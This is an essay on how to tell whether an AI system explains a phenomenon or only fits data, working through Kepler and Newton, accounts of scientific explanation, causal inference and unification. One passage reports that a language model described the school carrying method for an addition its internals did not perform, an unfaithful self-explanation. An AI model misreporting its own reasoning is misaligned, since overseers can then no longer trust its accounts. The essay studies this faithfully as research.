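# What evidence would show that an AI system explains rather than fits

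## The difference between fitting and explaining

A prediction states how a case that nobody has yet examined will turn out, while an explanation is an account of why something is so. A good scientific theory usually provides both. Philosophers disagree about what makes an account explanatory (candidates include derivation from laws, the tracing of causes and unification), but few would now deny that a source can give accurate predictions without such an account. For example, a tide table gives the time of high water without describing the Moon's role in causing it.

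The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because most current systems learn from examples. Training adjusts a system's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the examples, and no programmer writes in a theory of the subject. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, points out that a common kind of neural network is literally a curve fitter, because it computes a surface made of many flat pieces, which training adjusts to fit the data. Such systems predict the weather and the shapes of proteins very accurately. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, still class them as predictors and deny that they explain. Freeborn credits them with real understanding, but says it is fragmented and rarely amounts to a theory.

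Here, a fitted prediction means an output that extends a regularity found in data, with no account of what produces that regularity.

### Kepler's rule and Newton's formula

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found a regularity in the motions of the planets. UNLV's *Kepler's third law*, a teaching page of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, gives it with the period P in years and the average distance from the Sun, a, in astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, about 150 million kilometres):

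P² = a³

The fit is close. The textbook chapter hosted by Expert TA puts Saturn at 9.54 units with a period of 29.46 years, so P² is 867.9 and a³ is 868.3. If an analyst had worked out the rule from the other planets alone, Saturn would be held-out data, which a modeller keeps out of training and uses to test predictions. The rule gives a period of 29.47 years from Saturn's distance, so it would pass the test easily.

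Isaac Newton's *Principia* (1687) derives the regularity from laws of motion and a force of gravity, which grows with the masses of the two bodies and weakens with the square of the distance between them. The derivation leads to a slightly different formula, as OpenStax's *Newton’s Universal Law of Gravitation* shows. With masses in units of the Sun's mass,

a³ = (M₁ + M₂) × P²

where M₁ is the mass of the star and M₂ that of the planet. For the Sun, M₁ is 1, and the planets are so light that the sum hardly differs from 1. Even Jupiter has only about a thousandth of the Sun's mass. Including it shortens Jupiter's predicted period of nearly twelve years by about two days, while rounding Jupiter's distance to 5.20 units already leaves the period uncertain by about six days either way. On data of that precision the two formulas fit equally well, and nothing in the planetary table favours one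 over the other.

For a planet at distance 1 from a star of two solar masses, Kepler's rule still gives a period of 1 year. Newton's formula gives P² = 1/2, so P is about 0.71 years. Moving to another star is a distribution shift, which means that the cases met in use differ from those a system was trained or tested on. Kepler's rule also fails for moons within the Solar System. Macmillan's *Newton's Form of Kepler's Third Law* gives the orbit of Io, a moon of Jupiter, as 421,600 kilometres in radius and 1.77 days in period. For that radius, P² = a³ predicts a period of about 1.3 hours.

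An analyst could make Kepler's rule predict well for Jupiter's moons, and for the planets of other stars, by fitting a separate constant to observed orbits in each system. Newton's formula gives the constant to anyone who knows the mass of the central body, without any orbits to fit. The formula also lets an analyst calculate the mass from an orbit. OpenStax, for example, calculates that a star has twice the Sun's mass if a planet orbits it at 1 AU in 0.71 years. Kepler's rule doesn't allow this calculation because it has no term for mass.

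The Sun's mass, which is missing from Kepler's rule, also matters when the question is about change. An intervention sets a variable from outside, as in an experiment. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had something been different. Newton's formula implies that if the Sun had twice its mass and the Earth kept its distance, the year would last about 258 days. Kepler's rule, read as a rule for any star, implies that the year would stay the same. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the philosopher James Woodward's view that claims of this kind are the content of a causal explanation.

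Fitting and explaining differ by degree. Freeborn places Kepler between Brahe, whose tables of observations allowed little more than interpolation, and Newton, who could derive the ellipses but could not explain why gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Kepler's ellipses account for something in Brahe's tables, so whether a formula counts as a fit or an explanation depends partly on what one wants it to account for.

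### Why accuracy cannot settle the matter

Any finite set of observations is compatible with infinitely many rules that disagree about other cases. A learner therefore needs some preference among those rules to predict cases it has not seen. Its inductive bias is the kinds of function it tends to settle on when the data allow more than one. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study of networks trained on planetary orbits, starts from a theorem that no learning procedure does better than any other when averaged over every function that could have produced the data. Testing on held-out data helps, but it eliminates only the rules that fail on the kind of case held out.

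One might still hope that, among the rules on offer, the most accurate is the likeliest to be true. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows why this inference fails. The paper concerns statistical models and takes explanation to mean causal explanation, so it does not cover every account of the subject, but its central argument needs only a formula for error. Let Y be the outcome for a new case with input x, let f(x) be its true average, and let f̂(x) be the estimate that a model makes after fitting a sample. The expected squared error has three parts:

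E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = Var(Y) + [E f̂(x) − f(x)]² + Var(f̂(x))

Var(Y) is noise, the scatter that would remain even if we knew the true function exactly. The middle term is squared bias, the error from using a model of the wrong form. The last term is variance, how much the estimate would change from one sample to another. A researcher who wants to represent the causes correctly tries to remove bias, while a forecaster wants the smallest total and will accept some bias if doing so reduces variance by more.

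Shmueli's appendix works this out for a linear model. Suppose that an outcome truly depends on two variables, x₁ and x₂, and that a modeller leaves x₂ out. The false model predicts better on average whenever

σ² > β₂² × S

where σ² is the variance of the noise, β₂ is the true effect of x₂, and S is the sum of squares of x₂ in the sample after one subtracts whatever x₁ already predicts of it. Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let the noise have variance 4 and let β₂ be 0.3. If x₂ has variance 1 and no correlation with x₁, S is roughly the number of observations. With 20 observations the right-hand side is 1.8, and the false model wins. With 100 it is 9, and the true model wins. So the false model gains from noisy data, small samples, weak omitted effects and inputs that overlap. It also gains when the omitted variable barely varies, and this is Kepler's situation exactly: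 every planet in the table orbits the same star, so the star's mass does not vary at all, and no quantity of planetary data could have shown that it matters.

In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered a million dollars for a ten per cent improvement in its predictions of customers' ratings. Shmueli reports that one of the leading teams tried adding facts about each film, such as its actors and director. The team thought these facts explained some of the customers' behaviour, but adding them did not improve the accuracy of its best-tuned models. The price of oil may also help to explain today's air fares but be useless for forecasting next year's, because nobody knows next year's oil price. Shmueli therefore treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate dimensions, with every model having some of each.

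As a network grows, its error on new data can fall, rise, and then fall again well past the size at which it fits its training data perfectly. Freeborn reviews the experiments that found this pattern. They contradict what textbooks used to say, that a model with too many parameters will memorise its sample and predict new cases badly. The error formula still holds, because it is an identity. A network's size is therefore no proof that it has only memorised its data. Good performance on new data doesn't show which of the possibilities listed in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) the network has learned: a genuine causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody has explained, or an accident of the training data.

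A medical case shows how hard it can be to tell fitting from explaining. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained in 2021 to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images but lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals. The positive and negative training images had come from different sources, and the networks were relying partly on signs of the source, such as the small markers that label a patient's left or right side. The researchers confirmed this by swapping the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's images, which shifted the networks' outputs much more than swapping equally large patches chosen at random.

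Testing at new hospitals exposed the reliance on markers because the markers differed there. Oh and Jin then consider a worse case, in which sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones in every hospital that anyone can test. A network that uses posture and a network that uses disease would then make identical predictions on all the available images and earn identical scores, and testing at more hospitals of the same kind would not distinguish them. An image of a sick patient lying as healthy patients do would distinguish them, but since none is available, somebody has to produce one by editing an image or by finding a ward that puts everyone in the same position. Both methods require some prior knowledge of the disease or the ward, which the networks' scores do not provide.

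Even if failure under distribution shift is evidence against an explanation, recent weather forecasting gives reason for caution about treating success as evidence for one. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four learned systems with the main European physics-based ensemble, which solves equations of atmospheric motion. The comparison covered land temperatures in 2022 that broke local records for 1979–2021. In forecasts made two days ahead, the learned systems had errors 18 to 34 per cent lower for record heat and 34 to 41 per cent lower for record cold, on a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. Results for wind were mixed. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that older learned systems, which issue a single forecast instead of a range, underestimated records.

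Much of the learned systems' advantage on heat came from fewer false alarms, and three of the four systems generally lost their lead at the heat-record threshold when the researchers checked the forecasts against a different reconstruction of the weather. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) also finds learned systems ahead on record heat, but does not rule out that they extrapolate poorly. A record in one place may also resemble weather in the training data from another, so the shift may be smaller than it looks. Still, systems with no explicit physics often beat a physics-based one on these scores, even beyond the local historical range. Accuracy under such a shift rules out reliance on the more fragile regularities, but it does not make a forecast an explanation of how the atmosphere works.

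### Three questions that need separate evidence

Disputes about whether an AI system "explains" often run three questions together:

- Does an output state a good explanation of something in the world?
- Do the network's inner workings carry explanatory structure, such as parts that correspond to the causes at work in the phenomenon?
- Is a self-explanation, the system's account of why it gave an output, faithful? A faithful self-explanation names the factors that really determined the output.

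A simple addition can show the difference between fitting and explaining. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path of computation estimated the rough size of the answer while a parallel path worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. That method correctly explains why 36 and 59 make 95, but it is a false account of what Claude did. Claude had not used a memorised table of sums either.

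We find out whether a proposed law or mechanism explains something in the world by testing it against the world, and the tests are the same whether a person, a neural network or a dream suggested it. Its origin does affect how much credit the system deserves. A model trained on physics textbooks that recites Newton's law has stated a good explanation, but it has shown almost no sign of explanatory capability, which is the ability to reliably produce new, correct explanations and not only repeat known ones.

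To learn how a model works, researchers need to look at its internal activity and preferably intervene on it. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found internal activity that represented Texas. They replaced it with the activity for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model was using the state as an intermediate step. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and treats any trained network that generalises as already containing explanations that researchers can extract. Posner and colleagues object that such research interprets the model rather than the world.

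Oh and Jin give the sharpest version of that objection. Two networks could both predict a phenomenon perfectly, one through parts that match the real mechanism and the other through quite different parts. Even if researchers describe both networks correctly, only one description is true of the phenomenon, and neither the accuracy of the predictions nor the faithfulness of the descriptions shows which. Oh and Jin argue that building known causes into the network before training does not solve the problem, because the modeller then supplies the structure that the network was supposed to reveal. The argument seems sound as far as it goes, but the descriptions are still useful as hypotheses that experiments on the phenomenon itself can test.

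Self-explanations need a different test because they must be checked against the system's own behaviour. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a factor into a prompt and records whether the decision changes. A faithful self-explanation should mention the factor if the decision changes and omit it otherwise, however convincing the explanation sounds. Self-explanations can still be informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a system's behaviour better after seeing its self-explanations, which for the best systems corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Most of the errors remained, and better predictions of a system's behaviour don't show whether its claims about planets or diseases are true.

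## Evidence required if explaining means deriving from laws or tracing causes

A tester needs a standard of explanation to judge whether an AI system's output explains something in the world, and philosophers have offered several. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that explaining an event means deducing it from laws of nature. Critics produced deductions that met the requirements but explained nothing, and much of the later work has defined explanation in terms of causes instead. These standards require different evidence, so a system could meet one and fail another.

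### Deduction from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, split an explanation into a sentence that describes the phenomenon and the sentences that account for it. The latter state general laws and, usually, particular conditions. There are four requirements:

- The description of the phenomenon follows logically from the laws and conditions.
- The derivation really needs the laws.
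- Experiment or observation could, at least in principle, test the laws and conditions.
- The laws and conditions are true.

Philosophers call the view that explaining means deriving from laws the deductive-nomological account (*nomos* is Greek for law). Hempel and Oppenheim's opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, whose column drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms and expands first, which leaves the mercury more room. Then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass. The laws of thermal expansion, the poor conductivity of glass and the facts about this thermometer together entail a drop followed by a rise. The account also covers explaining one law by deriving it from others, as when Newton's laws yield Kepler's.

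Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction share one logical form. Deriving the column's drop from laws and conditions is an explanation if we already know that the column dropped, and a prediction if we derive the drop beforehand. An explanation is therefore not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. On this view, a burst tyre does not fully explain why a car overturned, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst alone.

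The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* presents the best-known counterexample. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow about 17.3 metres long. The pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines entail the shadow's length and explain it. One can derive the height from the shadow's length in the same way, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres high. Similarly, if storms reliably follow a sharp fall in a barometer's reading, a forecaster can deduce a storm from the fall, but the fall does not cause the storm, because low air pressure causes both.

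A defender can reply that explanation requires both deduction from laws and some further condition that supplies the direction. Everyday explanations are a problem even for this weaker claim. The philosopher Michael Scriven pointed out that "my knee hit the desk" explains why an inkwell tipped over, though the speaker cites no law. Hempel answered that the speaker tacitly claims that one exists. But people understand the remark without knowing the law, so it is hard to see how the law could give them that understanding.

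The account implies a partly mechanical test for an AI system. The system must first state its laws and conditions. A logician or a proof-checking program then checks that the phenomenon follows from them, and removes the laws one at a time to see whether the derivation still holds. Experimenters test the laws on other cases. A forecast alone fails at the first step because it includes no laws.

But a tester can easily repair a bare forecast so that it passes. Any trained network computes some function f. The statement "in every case of this kind the outcome is f(x)" is general, and together with the input x it entails the forecast. If the statement is true, every accurate forecast counts as an explanation unless we deny that the statement is a law. Hempel knew that some true generalisations are accidents. If every member of a school board is bald, membership doesn't explain anyone's baldness.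 But he never found a satisfactory criterion for telling laws from accidents, and called the problem "highly recalcitrant".

Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *DN-Hypo-Pipeline*, ran into this problem when they used the deductive form to structure hypotheses from language models. In their workflow, a model reads a research paper, identifies the phenomenon, describes the process that produced it, and proposes laws that connect the properties involved. It then ranks the laws and builds a derivation around each of the best. For three famous papers about neural networks, four language models produced 60 ideas with this workflow and 12 when asked for ideas directly.

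Four language models and three human experts scored every idea for validity, novelty, significance and potential. Both panels gave the law-guided ideas higher scores on average. Using the median of each group of five, the human experts still favoured the law-guided ideas, but the models' scores for the two kinds of idea did not differ significantly (p = 0.086). The best law-guided ideas averaged 53 points out of 80 from the models, against 46.3 for the direct ones. That comparison favours the law-guided workflow because it sets the best of five attempts against a single attempt.

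These scores measure how promising an idea looks, not whether the laws are true or are even laws. For the paper that introduced residual learning, a technique for training very deep networks, one of the top-ranked "laws" was residual learning itself. Lin and colleagues concede that the deductive criterion is "too permissive" by itself, and that a generated law can satisfy it formally and still be spurious. They added a requirement that each law concern causal processes at work in the phenomenon. But since a language model selects those processes, they acknowledge that in practice the requirement checks little more than the model's self-consistency.

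### Processes and mechanisms

The requirement that Lin and colleagues added comes from Wesley Salmon, who spent decades trying to say why a barometer reading doesn't explain a storm. His first answer was that a factor helps to explain an outcome if it changes the outcome's probability. A barometer reading doesn't change the probability of a storm once the air pressure is known. But several causal arrangements produce that same pattern. The pressure might cause both the reading and the storm, the reading might cause the pressure and the pressure the storm, or the storm might cause the pressure and the pressure the reading.

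By 1984 Salmon had given up the purely statistical approach and required a physical connection. A causal process, in Salmon's sense, can carry a mark. A scuff on a baseball travels with the ball, but a distortion in a moving shadow vanishes once the shadow moves past whatever distorted it. Two causal processes interact when they meet and both change. On this account, explaining an event means tracing the processes and interactions that led to it. An explanation of a cue ball striking the eight ball, for example, would include the cue, the two balls and their collisions, but not a shadow that crosses the table.

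Christopher Hitchcock showed that this account doesn't identify which property of a causal process explains the outcome. A cue leaves blue chalk on the cue ball, and some of the chalk passes to the eight ball when they collide. The process carries the chalk mark just as it carries momentum, but only the momentum explains where the eight ball goes. In 1997 Salmon conceded the point and proposed requiring both a connecting process and a statistical difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that the combination works, because the statistics leave the causal arrangement open and the processes still don't identify the property that matters. Taken literally, the account also disqualifies Newton's theory of gravity, in which the Sun pulls on the planets with nothing travelling between them. That seems to me unacceptable, given how much Newton's formula settles that Kepler's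 rule leaves open.

Biologists rarely have universal laws to work from, and they usually explain something by describing how it works. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly take a system from a starting state to a finishing one. Their main example is the signal between two nerve cells. The first cell releases transmitter molecules, which drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing its voltage. If a biologist writes the stages as A→B→C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation is incomplete wherever nobody can say what that activity is. A randomised trial can establish that a drug cures a disease without identifying any part of the mechanism.

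Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanism needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes the dispute over the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse. The model gave a role to channels opening and closing in the cell membrane but did not specify the molecules that open and close them. Carl Craver calls it a sketch of a mechanism. Critics answer that omitting detail can improve an explanation, or at least not harm it. Mechanists can reply that they ask only for relevant detail, but then they need a way to decide what is relevant.

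Experiments offer a practical way to decide, and the same experiments can test an AI system. The system names the parts of the mechanism and predicts, before the results are known, what removing or blocking each part will do. For the two nerve cells, it should predict that blocking the receptors silences the second cell but leaves the release of transmitter intact. It should also predict that the second cell will respond if an experimenter prevents the release and puts transmitter into the gap by hand. A system that has learned only that the second cell fires after the first has no basis for either prediction. The test should include parts that do not matter, such as the chalk on the ball, where the system should predict no change. A part may still matter even if removing it changes nothing, because living things often have a second route that takes over when the first fails. A good account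 would name that route and predict the effect of blocking both.

Geneticists can already run tests of this kind because they can switch off single genes. Posner and colleagues review studies of large networks trained on the gene activity of individual cells. In one study, the networks' internal patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others. In another, such networks did no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of disturbing a gene.

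### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward's account still relies on experiment but does not require a complete mechanism. In his 2003 version, an explanation needs a generalisation relating an outcome E to variables C, and a statement of the values C actually took. E must follow from these two together. The generalisation must also correctly describe how E would change if someone intervened to change C, so that it can be used to answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

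Woodward (1997) illustrates the idea with the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. Coulomb's law gives the contribution of each small piece of charge, and adding up the contributions gives

E = λ / (2π ε₀ r)

where λ is the charge per unit length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. The derivation satisfies Hempel and Oppenheim, but Woodward's interest is in what else Coulomb's law can do. It also gives the field for a wire bent into a loop, or for the same charge spread over a sphere or a flat sheet. Doubling the distance halves the field of the long wire, quarters the field outside a sphere, and makes no difference near a very large sheet. A formula fitted to measurements around straight wires would reproduce the first result and offer nothing on the other two.

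The account handles the earlier puzzles. Sawing a metre off the flagpole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow with a second lamp doesn't change the pole. Forcing the barometer's needle down doesn't cause a storm, and wiping off the chalk doesn't redirect the ball. The account also doesn't require explanations to use universal laws. Hooke's law, that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, holds only until the spring is overstretched. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a far wider range of interventions, though it too fails where the effects of general relativity become important. Both laws explain, but we can use the gravitational law to answer more questions.

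Many philosophers object that Woodward never says what makes such claims about interventions true. They want an underlying basis, perhaps in the powers of objects or in laws of nature. Woodward replies that ordinary science provides whatever basis we need. For example, Newton's theory explains why a bottle would fall if somebody let go of it. Another objection, which matters more for testing machines, is that if the better explanation is the one that answers more questions, the most detailed description will always be the best explanation. A simulation of every molecule in a gas would then explain the gas better than the gas laws do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Woodward has since responded to this, but a tester who only counts correct answers would still reward detail.

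To test a system on this account, the tester has it predict the results of interventions that nobody has yet carried out. The tester varies one factor at a time, includes factors that should make no difference, and makes the values more extreme until the predictions fail. The point of failure marks the limit of the range over which the system's generalisation holds. The account is less clear about a network that predicts everything correctly but cannot state any generalisation. The function it computes might meet Woodward's condition on interventions, but nobody could yet write that function down as an explanation.

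### Why observation is not enough

Most training data record what happened without an experimenter intervening. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) ranks causal questions on three levels. The lowest concerns association, or what seeing X suggests about Y. The middle level concerns interventions, and the highest concerns counterfactuals about cases whose actual outcome is known.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that data from one level almost always leave questions at higher levels open. "Almost always" means that a causal model picked at random has zero probability of being an exception, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly one half. This result, the causal hierarchy theorem, holds however much data or computing power a learner has.

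An example with two variables shows why. Suppose a machine has a lever, which is up or down, and a pump, which is running or stopped. In one model, the lever is up at random half the time, and the pump follows the lever nine times in ten. In the other, the pump runs at random half the time, and the lever follows the pump nine times in ten.

| | The lever drives the pump | The pump moves the lever |
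|---|---|---|
| Lever up, pump running | 45% | 45% |
| Lever down, pump stopped | 45% | 45% |
| Lever up, pump stopped | 5% | 5% |
| Lever down, pump running | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that the pump runs when an observer sees the lever up | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that the pump runs when somebody pushes the lever up | 90% | 50% |

A network trained on a million observations of this machine could predict the pump from the lever as well as anyone can, and the observations would still fit both models equally well. Pushing the lever a few dozen times would show which model is correct.

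The theorem does not rule out inferring causes from observations combined with causal assumptions. If we know that an operator sets the lever by tossing a coin, we can rule out the second model without touching the machine. With more variables, patterns of independence can also hint at the direction of causation. Across many flagpoles and times of day, the height of the pole is not correlated with the angle of the sun, but the length of the shadow is, which suggests that the shadow is the effect. Woodward has gone further and argued that the direction of explanation consists in such patterns, a claim that Elliott and Lange (2021) dispute in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*. Even using these patterns only as evidence of direction assumes that the independence is not a coincidence.

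Similarly, experiments can leave counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose half the patients in a trial recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing to anybody, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and keep everyone else from recovering. Both possibilities give the same result in any trial that compares groups, but only under the first would a patient who took the drug and recovered have recovered without it. Telling them apart requires knowing something about how the drug works, so mechanisms are worth looking for even where experiments are plentiful.

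### Whether text escapes the limit

Language models learn from text, which can report interventions as well as observations. For example, a paper may report that a cell stopped responding when researchers blocked its receptors. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that a model trained on scientific writing learns causal structure this way, because the writers understood that structure and their sentences reflect it. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) argues instead that models train only on factual cases and can therefore approximate only the factual part of the range of possible outcomes, which would explain why they make mistakes when a question changes a premise.

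The causal hierarchy theorem does not decide between them, because it limits only what a learner can infer from observing the lever and the pump. A written report that somebody pushed the lever is a different kind of evidence, even for a reader who never touches the machine. Text can therefore in principle teach a model the answers to questions about intervention, though it does so most directly for systems on which people have already experimented. For a new phenomenon, the model must apply causal knowledge from similar cases or obtain new experimental results.

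A model must also use the experimental reports when ordinary correlations point the other way. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested this with small networks and numerical records from 50 invented worlds. In each world, raising X raised Y, but a hidden common cause made the two negatively correlated. The networks saw four records from a world and then predicted Y for several imposed values of X. Given only records of interventions on X, a network got the direction right in 41 worlds and wrong in 4, about as many errors as sampling noise would produce. Given two interventions and two observations, another network was right in 18 and wrong in 19. With observations alone, the figures were 7 and 29. In the remaining worlds, the predictions barely changed with X.

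The network that saw mixed records had learned from interventions. When Xun deleted the observations from its input, it got the direction right in 7 of the 9 worlds that could be scored. Doubling the number of interventions while keeping the observations did not produce the same improvement. Training on a larger share of interventional examples also did not help networks that saw only observations when tested. Even at 0.93 billion parameters, networks given mixed records reversed the direction in about 32 per cent of worlds, compared with 6 per cent for those given interventions alone. These networks read numbers rather than prose and are far smaller than commercial language models, so the rates may not carry over. But the results show that a learner can follow the correlation even when its input includes experimental evidence.

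### The case for keeping prediction and explanation together

Some philosophers think the reaction against Hempel and Oppenheim went too far. Heather Douglas argued in 2009 that explanations are tools for generating new predictions, and that accounts of explanation suffer when they neglect this. Douglas did not revive the thesis that explanation and prediction share one logical form. Posner and colleagues deny that today's predictive networks explain, but they also call prediction and explanation "intimately linked". In their view, predicting means running mechanisms one already has, and explaining means discovering and improving them.

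The causal tests support this position up to a point. A system's answer about what will happen if an experimenter blocks a receptor or bends a wire is a prediction, and the experimenter scores it as one. The flagpole example is consistent with this. Someone who believed that shadows determine the heights of poles could calculate every height correctly from undisturbed shadows, and would go wrong only when asked what happens to the pole if a second lamp shortens the shadow. Prediction can therefore be evidence of explanation if the tester chooses cases where the rival accounts imply different results.

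## Evidence required if explaining means unifying, resisting change or giving understanding

Causal tests do not apply to every explanation. Mathematicians, for example, distinguish proofs that show why a theorem holds from proofs that show only that it holds, although no theorem causes another. Several philosophers instead identify an explanation by how many facts it connects, how tightly the facts constrain its details, what question it answers, or what a scientist can do with it.

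### Few patterns, many facts

Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that science gives understanding by reducing the number of facts we have to accept without explanation. Newton's laws, for instance, yield both Kepler's laws and Galileo's law of falling bodies. Friedman counted laws, which requires deciding when one law is acceptable independently of another. *Explanation = Unification?* raises serious objections to his use of independent acceptability. Kitcher's 1989 *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* counts patterns of argument instead.

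On Kitcher's account, an argument explains if it belongs to the set of arguments that best unifies what we believe. Each argument in the set follows a pattern, which is a derivation with blanks in place of some words, plus instructions for filling the blanks and a note of which lines follow from which. One of Kitcher's examples is Mendel's genetics. A gene has two variants, A and a. Individuals with AA or Aa show one trait, and those with aa show another. A parent passes on each of its two copies with probability one half. From this we can derive the expected mix of traits among the offspring, which is three to one for two Aa parents. The same pattern applies to wrinkled peas and albino mice. A set unifies better if it yields more conclusions, uses fewer patterns and leaves less freedom in filling the blanks.

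This gives Kitcher an answer to the flagpole problem that does not start from causes. We already derive the sizes of things from how they formed and what has happened to them since, and this pattern covers poles, mountains and embryos. Deriving heights from shadows as well would add a second pattern, while deriving them only from shadows would leave out unlit objects. Someone could object that an unlit pole still has a disposition to cast a shadow, and that the lining of an embryo's gut would cast one if a biologist unrolled it. Kitcher replies that this "disposition" groups different properties under one name, and he bans such predicates. The ban seems reasonable, but the tester must still judge which predicates are artificial.

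Kitcher himself noticed that someone could cheat by listing the conclusions of any good pattern, replacing the pattern with "p, therefore p", and allowing only sentences from the list to replace p. The new pattern yields the same conclusions under equally strict instructions but explains nothing. Kitcher therefore excluded patterns that could derive any sentence if their instructions were relaxed. Gijsbers (2011) shows in *Explanation and determination* that this remedy fails, because it doesn't exclude patterns such as "x is bigger than the Moon, therefore x is bigger than the Moon". A computer's lookup table works much like these patterns. Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert avoid the problem by counting premises against unification, so that deriving a fact from itself adds no unification.

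### Counting the bits

Description length puts numbers on this trade between premises and conclusions. For a theory T and data D, the total is

L = L(T) + L(D | T)

where L(T) is the number of bits it takes to write the theory in an agreed code, and L(D | T) is the number it takes to recover the data with the theory's help. A bit is one yes-or-no choice. The best theory on this measure has the smallest total.

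Suppose we want to record planets' periods to four figures, and already have their distances and the masses of their stars. Each period is one of 10,000 possible values, so recording it takes 13.3 bits. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that Kepler's rule takes 30 bits to write, Newton's formula takes 40, and correcting the small errors of either takes 4 bits per planet. Kepler's rule also needs a fitted 13.3-bit constant for every star other than the Sun.

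| Total bits | The Sun's eight planets | The same, plus ten stars with four planets each |
|---|---|---|
| List every period | 106 | 638 |
| Kepler's rule | 62 | 355 |
| Newton's formula | 72 | 232 |

When the data cover only the Solar System, Kepler's rule scores higher on unification, because the extra term in Newton's formula adds nothing there. Once the data include other stars, Newton's formula scores much higher. A tester who measures unification therefore has to supply facts from more than one field.

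Some philosophers go further and identify understanding with compression. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) attributes such a theory to Daniel Wilkenfeld. The lever and the pump are a counterexample to any simple version of it. If the two agree nine times in ten, a good code needs about 1.47 bits per observation instead of 2, which saves over half a million bits in a million observations. But the model in which the lever drives the pump saves exactly as much as the model in which the pump moves the lever, because both need the same two numbers and give every observation the same probability.

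The direction of time causes a similar problem. Using Newton's laws, an astronomer can calculate from Mars's position today where it was last year as easily as where it will be next year. The backward derivation uses the same laws and yields as many conclusions, but Mars's current position does not explain its earlier one. Gijsbers argues that Kitcher's theory cannot account for this asymmetry, and *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* (2022) considers the failure fatal.

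Unification is still of some use as a test for an AI system. The tester counts the theory, every fitted constant and every exception against the system, then adds facts from a field the system has not seen. A theory that unifies should cover these facts with few additions. If they include the results of interventions, the test avoids ties like the one between the lever and the pump.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

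The physicist David Deutsch holds that good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that they stop explaining if their details are changed. His standard example is the seasons. In the Greek myth, winter comes because Demeter, goddess of the harvest, grieves while her daughter Persephone spends part of each year in the underworld. A storyteller could make Demeter angry instead of sad, or replace her with another god, and winter would still follow. If the Greeks had learned that Australia has summer during their winter, they could have added that Demeter's grief chills only the lands near her.

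The modern explanation starts from the Earth's axis, which leans 23.4 degrees from the perpendicular to its orbit and keeps pointing the same way. At a northern latitude L outside the tropics and the Arctic, the height of the noon sun is therefore

- 90 − L + 23.4 degrees at midsummer
- 90 − L − 23.4 degrees at midwinter

In Athens, at latitude 38, this puts the noon sun 75.4 degrees above the horizon at midsummer and 28.6 degrees at midwinter. Ignoring the atmosphere, a square metre of level ground there gets about twice as much noon sunlight at midsummer as at midwinter. The same geometry implies opposite seasons in the southern hemisphere and a midnight sun beyond latitude 66.6. If the tilt were 10 degrees, the midnight sun would occur only beyond latitude 80. If a changing distance from the Sun replaced the tilt, both hemispheres would have summer together. Deutsch uses "reach" for an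 explanation's power to solve problems beyond the one that prompted it, and the tilt explanation also accounts for seasons on Mars.

To apply the criterion, the tester lists the parts of a proposed explanation, replaces them one at a time with alternatives of the same kind, and has someone try to derive the facts again each time. If the facts still follow whatever replaces a part, that part does not help explain them. The tester can also give the system a false report, such as that both hemispheres have summer in June, and ask why. If the system accounts for the false report as readily as for the true one, its accounts are as flexible as the myth.

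A fitted formula can be hard to vary too. Kepler's rule makes a planet's period equal to its distance raised to the power 1.5. An exponent of 1.4 would make Saturn's year last 23.5 years instead of 29.5. The data therefore fix the exponent, but the rule contains no reason for it. In Newton's derivation, the exponent follows from the way gravity weakens with distance. If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square, the exponent would be 2. So the tester needs to vary the reasons as well as the numbers.

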